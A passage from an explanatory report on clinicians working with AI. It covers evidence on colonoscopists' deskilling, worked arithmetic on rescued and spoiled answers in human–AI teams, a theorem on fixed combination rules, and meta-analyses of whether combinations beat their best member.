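Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this but attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Some of the extra examinations therefore replaced screening, so doctors' total workload may have risen much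 less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether doctors were hurrying.

The patients also changed, with their median age falling from 62 to 59 and the share who were men rising from 38.0% to 45.4%. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Even a ten-percentage-point fall in the share of older patients would have lowered the detection rate by only about two points, and the extra men would have raised it by about half a point. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding left the result almost unchanged, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, so other differences could remain.

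The date determined whether the software was on, so doctors could not choose which examinations went unassisted. This avoided the selection problem in the German mammography study, where radiologists chose their own viewer. However, using dates makes the assisted and unassisted patients in the second period comparable with each other, but not with patients from the first period.

The assisted examinations give reason to doubt that loss of skill explains the whole fall. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them (186 of 734), down from 28.4% without the software a few months earlier. In a trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same product raised detection by about 20%, and a similar gain here would have brought the rate to about 34%. If doctors had merely become worse at noticing polyps, the software should have pointed out many of those they missed. Hurried examinations, or fewer adenomas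 among the patients, would have lowered detection both with and without the software. The software may also have helped less than it did in the trial, as in many studies of routine use.

The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. But this would not explain why rates at the other two centres also fell slightly. A comparison with centres that had not adopted the software would have shown whether detection fell that winter anyway.

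If the software was responsible, doctors may have paid less attention rather than lost skill. The study includes only about 39 assisted colonoscopies per doctor, which seems too few to undo decades of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who over-rely on the software become less motivated and focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using such software.

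In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less worrying interpretation. They think doctors may put less effort into spotting polyps and more into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each polyp. This could be a sensible use of attention while the software is on, but it becomes unsafe if doctors can't switch back when it fails. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say trials should determine "whether this effect is genuine".

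### Later studies of unassisted skill

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before | With software | After removal |
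|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's rate without the software differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with rates between about 23% (a fall) and about 31% (a rise), so a moderate loss remains possible. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

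The Norwegian and Polish results are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear after the software is removed. Their measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would not detect a decline in detection limited to those.

A Japanese study came closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors worked both with and without the software throughout. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years and found no decline in unassisted detection (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). Doctors who started with higher detection rates improved. They may have learned from the software, or just from three more years of practice. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the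 research team included developers of the system.

There is much less evidence from other specialties. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that only the Polish study provided direct evidence on whether clinicians retain their skills after using AI.

### How lost skill affects the combination

Suppose the camera shows 1,000 adenomas and the software marks 900 of them. The doctor accepts every correct mark and, in this simplified example, is as likely to notice an unmarked adenoma as any other. At first she finds 70% without help. Later she finds only 55%, a relative fall similar to the one in Poland:

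| Adenomas found | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 700 | 550 |
| Software alone | 900 | 900 |
| Doctor with software | 970 | 955 |

Of the 100 adenomas that the software misses, the doctor at first finds 70 and later only 55. The number that both miss rises by half, from 30 to 45, but the combined detection rate falls only from 97% to 95.5%, so a hospital that monitors only assisted examinations might not notice. If the software stopped working, the doctor would find 150 fewer adenomas than she would have at first.

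A hospital that still used the old figure of 700 would overestimate how well she could work without the software. But comparing assisted examinations with her current unassisted ones would exaggerate the software's benefit, because she and the software together find 405 more adenomas than she now finds alone, but only 255 more than she originally found alone. In the Polish data, the assisted rate of 25.3% was 2.9 points higher than the unassisted rate at the time but 3.1 points lower than the earlier unassisted rate.

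Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this problem may have inflated the benefit in randomised trials, because doctors in the unassisted group may also have been using the software with other patients. The problem can't easily explain the American result, since detection rose at the facilities that received the software and the comparison facilities did not receive it.

### Practice without the software

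Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling periods with the software off, in routine work or in simulation, and keeping separate records of doctors' performance with and without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend sessions without the software for trainees, along with tests of competence and teaching on serrated polyps.

These are sensible precautions, but the studies have not shown that they work. In the second period, the Polish doctors already performed 47% of their examinations without the software. If the software caused the fall, that much unassisted practice was not enough to prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on what they miss.

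Separate records of unassisted colonoscopies would help, but they can't quickly show whether one doctor is getting worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, an audit would need about 820 unassisted colonoscopies from before the software was introduced and another 820 from afterwards. The Polish doctors averaged only 42 before and 34 after. Hospitals would have to combine results from many doctors or wait years for a reliable answer about one.

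Another option is to ask doctors for their own judgement before showing them the software's, as with the safety net in the German mammography study. This is harder during a colonoscopy, because the camera may have moved past the spot by the time the software's mark appears.

Pedersen and colleagues favour giving the software to less experienced doctors first, because only they found more polyps with it. But Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that an editorial on the American study warns that trainees could come to depend on the software, which would hide their weaknesses until it was taken away. The Norwegian trial offers some reassurance about doctors who have already done at least 100 colonoscopies, but three of its seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer after the software was removed. The trial did not include complete beginners, who would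 have had no unassisted skill to fall back on.

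## When a combination beats its best member

In the adenoma example, the doctor and the software together found more growths than either did alone, because she noticed some that the software missed and accepted all its correct marks. Real doctors also reject some correct advice, so a combination gains on some cases and loses on others. Campagner and colleagues count these gains and losses by giving each case three digits, which show whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). For example, a radiologist who keeps her correct answer despite wrong advice produces the pattern 101.

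### Rescued and spoiled answers

The table shows how often each of the eight patterns occurred in two clinical datasets. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans. In the other, from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of lesions in the large bowel. The clinicians first answered alone, then saw the machine's answer and made the final decision.

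| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | The clinician rejected right advice | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | The clinician accepted right advice | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | The clinician followed wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | The clinician overrode wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
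| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 947 | 6,464 |

The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the machine is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the machine's total from the final one cancels 011 and 111, which leaves:

right final decisions − right machine answers = (001 + 101) − (010 + 110)

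Patterns 001 and 101 are machine errors that the clinician rescued, while 010 and 110 are machine successes that she spoiled. The final decision beats the machine only if she rescues more answers than she spoils. The same subtraction for her own first answers gives:

right final decisions − right first answers = (001 + 011) − (100 + 110)

Complementarity requires both differences to be positive.

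On the knee scans, the radiologists corrected 203 of the machine's errors but got 249 cases wrong that the machine had got right, so they gave 46 fewer correct answers than the machine. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, while the machine's was 80%. If they had accepted 47 more of the 238 correct suggestions they rejected, they would have beaten the machine by one answer.

The endoscopists' final answers were right 1,199 times when the machine was wrong, and wrong 424 times when the machine was right. They also corrected 1,072 of their own first answers and changed 713 right ones to wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for their first answers and 73% for the machine.

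The radiologists had more to gain, because either they or the machine were right on 95% of the knee readings, compared with 87% for the endoscopists and the machine on the bowel lesions. But the endoscopists came much closer to their limit because they accepted correct advice far more often.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues analysed five other datasets in the same way. The percentages below come from their counts. The last two columns cover only cases where the clinician and the machine at first disagreed.

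| Dataset | Clinician alone | Machine alone | Final decision | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
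| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |

All seven datasets show augmentation, but only the last three show complementarity. Those are also the three in which the clinicians were more accurate than the machine.

In the four datasets where clinicians fell short of the machine, they did so mainly because they relied on it too little. Clinicians who were initially right followed wrong advice at most 15% of the time, while those who were initially wrong rejected right advice at least 59% of the time. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which people rely too much on a strong machine and stop correcting it.

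Three in seven is not an estimate of how often complementarity occurs in practice, because only the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used a real AI system. In the other five, the researchers simulated the machine's answers, so they determined its accuracy and where it erred. For three datasets, the counts exceed the number of readings the paper describes. The spinal X-ray counts total 288, for instance, but seven orthopaedists reading 12 images would make only 84 decisions.

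Some of the gain may also have come from clinicians looking at each case twice. In the colitis dataset, the final decisions included 70 more right answers than the first ones, but 37 of those came from cases where the clinician and the machine had agreed. If there are only two possible answers, a machine that agrees with a clinician gives her no reason to change her mind, so the clinicians in those cases may have noticed something on the second look. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would need to compare these clinicians with others who read each case twice without a machine.

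A yes-or-no verdict can also exaggerate small differences. The colitis dataset counts as a success because the final decisions were 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the clinicians alone. The small-bowel dataset counts as a failure because the final decisions were 0.5 points less accurate than the machine. Ferrario and colleagues object that complementarity doesn't account for the size of a gain or the burdens it brings, such as longer decisions or extra training. A hospital might reasonably turn down a gain of 1.6 points if clinicians had to read every case twice to get it.

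### How much does the theorem add?

Campagner and colleagues prove several theorems about the eight patterns. The simplest assumes that when the person and the machine agree, the final decision matches their answer, which rules out 001 and 110. Complementarity then occurs exactly when people override wrong advice more often than they reject right advice (101 outnumbers 010) and accept right advice more often than they follow wrong advice (011 outnumbers 100).

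Their most general theorem drops that assumption, but its two conditions are just the subtractions above with the terms rearranged. Any dataset will satisfy it, so the seven clinical datasets illustrate the theorem without testing it. The theorem also can't be used to predict whether a new combination will work, because nobody can count the patterns until the true answers are known.

The theorems are more useful for finding out what went wrong. If a machine is more accurate than the clinicians using it, and they never change an answer they share with it, a hospital can tell whether the combination beats the machine by checking whether clinicians correctly overrule it (101) more often than they wrongly overrule it (010). If they don't, the hospital can ask whether they are rejecting too much correct advice or have too few machine errors to correct.

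Appropriate reliance, a common goal for users of AI, is not the same as complementarity. Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting right advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than following it. The colitis clinicians did not meet this definition, since they accepted only 34% of right advice, but they still beat the machine.

Appropriate reliance can also leave a combination less accurate than its best member. Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree on 400 cases, and the machine is right on 300 of them. If she accepts its answer on 180 of those 300 and keeps her own on 90 of the other 100, she meets the definition of appropriate reliance. But she rejects 120 of the machine's right answers and corrects only 90 of its wrong ones, so the machine would have done better alone.

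### Fixed rules can fail

Fixed rules, such as averaging two probabilities or following the more confident judge, cannot always prevent these losses. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that almost any fixed rule for turning judges' probabilities into yes-or-no answers will be less accurate than every one of the judges on some sets of cases. This is true even when each judge is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases a judge rates at 70% turn out to be positive. The only exceptions are rules that in effect always follow the same judge, except perhaps when another judge is completely certain.

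This limit applies both to rules that use only the judges' overall accuracies and to rules that use each judge's probability for every case. Campagner and colleagues describe it as a limit on the first kind only.

An example based on the construction in the proof shows how averaging can fail. A doctor and a machine rate 34 patients, and anyone rated above 50% counts as ill:

| Patients | Doctor | Machine | Average | Truth |
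|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | 60% | Healthy |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 70% | Ill |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% | Ill |
| 3 | 80% | 40% | 60% | Healthy |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | 70% | Ill |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | 90% | Ill |

The doctor and the machine are both calibrated. For example, of the five patients the doctor rates 40% likely to be ill, two are ill. She makes five errors, missing those two and wrongly calling three healthy patients ill after rating them at 80%. The machine also makes five errors. Averaging their ratings or following the more confident judge leads to the same six errors, because all six healthy patients are called ill.

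Together, the two judges' ratings contain enough information to classify every patient correctly. A hospital with records of both judges' ratings and the true outcomes would notice that patients rated 40% by one judge and 80% by the other are always healthy. It could then treat that combination as a negative result and make no errors. Neither judge's calibration shows this pattern, because calibration describes each judge's ratings separately.

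Peng and colleagues identify two ways to make a combination dependable. Either the judges make independent errors, as Condorcet's jury theorem assumes, or the designer learns from past cases how their judgements relate. CoDoC and other deferral systems take the second approach. Hospitals will usually need records of past cases, because a human and a machine that look at the same image are unlikely to make fully independent errors.

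The theorem guarantees only that some set of cases exists on which a given rule does badly. Such cases may be rare, so the theorem does not show that averaging usually fails. It also concerns the number of wrong yes-or-no answers. If judges are scored instead by the squared error of their probabilities, their average is never worse than the least accurate judge.

The exception for certainty suggests a simple arrangement in which one judge makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. This works only if people are right when they feel certain, and people who felt certain in the fact-checking experiment were often wrong.

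### Results pooled across experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and her co-authors, pools 370 results from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, a machine alone and the two together. It uses Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by their standard deviation so that researchers can compare experiments that used different scales.

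| Combination compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and machine | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better one, when people were ahead | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better one, when the machine was ahead | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with a machine did better than about 74% of people without one. Working with a machine helped people a good deal, but the combination usually did worse than its better member alone.

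Results in the comparison with the better member varied widely, and about 98% of that variation reflected real differences between experiments or conditions rather than chance in sampling participants. The experiments covered tasks from fake reviews to medical images, and their participants ranged from doctors to people paid to take part online. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

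Nearly all the experiments also tested advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and machines in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so they don't show whether dividing the work helps. The negative overall result is evidence against the usual ways of giving advice, but we can infer little from it about pooling or deferral. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) points out that complementarity is well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically.

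Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that combinations did better when people outperformed the machine on their own because people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust a machine. But the same pattern could arise even if everyone used advice equally well. Suppose that advice always raises people's accuracy by five percentage points. People who start at 80% will reach 85%, which is better than a machine with 75% accuracy. People who start at 70% will reach 75%, which is worse than a machine with 85% accuracy.

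Three of the seven clinical datasets support the arithmetic explanation. All three come from parts of one large European study and used simulated machines that were 80% to 83% accurate. The colitis clinicians accepted about a third of right advice, as did those who judged bleeding risk or small-bowel inflammation, but they followed more of the wrong advice. Yet only the colitis clinicians achieved complementarity, because only they were more accurate than the machine to begin with. The spinal X-ray clinicians, however, were very good at telling right advice from wrong, so skill in using advice can matter too.

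Most participants had little chance to develop that skill. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments and found that the typical one had a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. The average g against the better member was +0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without, but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

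Feedback seemed to matter most when the machine explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), while explanations with feedback were associated with a gain (+0.30) whose interval included zero. People may need to learn which explanations to trust. None of the experiments directly compared participants with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Feedback is also harder to provide in medicine than in a laboratory. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram may not find out for two years, and may never find out unless somebody tells her.

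### Clinical studies and newer machines

Medical studies show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinicians and the AI less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This doesn't show that deferral is worse in general, because a handover doesn't necessarily follow a rule that chooses the better judge for each case.

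Studies also measure different outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and finds that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. They usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured what happened to patients. Most studies reported benefits, particularly in diagnosis, but a reported benefit may mean only that doctors did better with AI than without it.

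The 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, note that most of the systems it covers were fairly simple classifiers, so its results may not apply to current ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, including language models. They used AI agents to find 420 suitable papers up to October 2026 and extract 1,955 results.

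On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank that loss to −0.20. Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a test of the AI alone, so the other 91% can't show whether a combination beat its better member. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the division may not be the cause.

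The agents could have missed studies or misread them. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong figures in the results of the 30 papers it checked.

The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so most of its experiments probably used models at least a year old. The 2024 meta-analysis predates all the current leading models, including the two used for the update, GPT-6 Astra to read papers and Claude Fable 5.1 to audit the work. The clinical studies that Liu and colleagues pooled in 2025 also predate both models. Newer models will more often outperform the people using them, and in that situation people advised by a model have tended to do worse than the model alone.

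### What separates the successes from the failures

The cases described earlier fit much of this account. Averaging worked well for face examiners and an algorithm of similar accuracy. Online volunteers were far less accurate than the system that advised them, and they remained less accurate after seeing its advice. CoDoC, which learned from records of both the clinicians and the algorithm, beat both on British mammograms but couldn't improve on the two best tuberculosis classifiers.

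Comparisons between cases can't isolate the effect of the method, because the people, machines and tasks also differed. The chest X-ray experiment gives better evidence because it combined the same radiologists and classifier in two ways. A formula that used both the radiologists' and the classifier's probabilities beat the classifier, while radiologists who saw the classifier's predictions did not improve on average, partly because of correlation neglect. However, the researchers fitted the formula to data, and the radiologists had no such data to learn from.

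Pooling physicians' diagnoses with a language model's also beat either alone, while physicians who consulted GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. This comparison is less direct because the two groups of physicians worked on different cases and the researchers scored their answers differently.

MASAI and the colonoscopy studies did not test the software alone, so they can't show whether the combination beat its best member. The cases also differ in their reference standards and in whether researchers measured the spread between decision-makers:

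| Case | Way of combining | Compared with | Reference standard | Spread between decision-makers measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms and skin lesions | Pooling doctors' judgements | Individual doctors, including the group's best | Patient's known condition | Yes |
| Fingerprints | Software search, then one or more examiners | Individual examiners | Known source of each print | Yes |
| Face identification | Averaging; advice | People alone and machine alone | Known identity | Yes, for averaging |
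| Chest X-rays | Advice | Radiologists alone, classifier alone and a formula combining them | Panel of five specialists | Yes |
| MASAI breast screening trial | Sorting scans, then advice | Two radiologists | Cancers diagnosed at screening or during follow-up | Not in the main results |
| CoDoC | Deferral | Clinicians alone and classifier alone | Cancer diagnosis during follow-up; sputum test for tuberculosis | Partly, by comparing individual readers |
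| Physicians and language models | Pooling; advice | Physicians alone and model alone | Known diagnosis; graders' scores | Partly, through changes in very low scores |
| Polish colonoscopy study | Advice during the examination | Unassisted examinations before and after the software's introduction | None for missed growths | Between centres |
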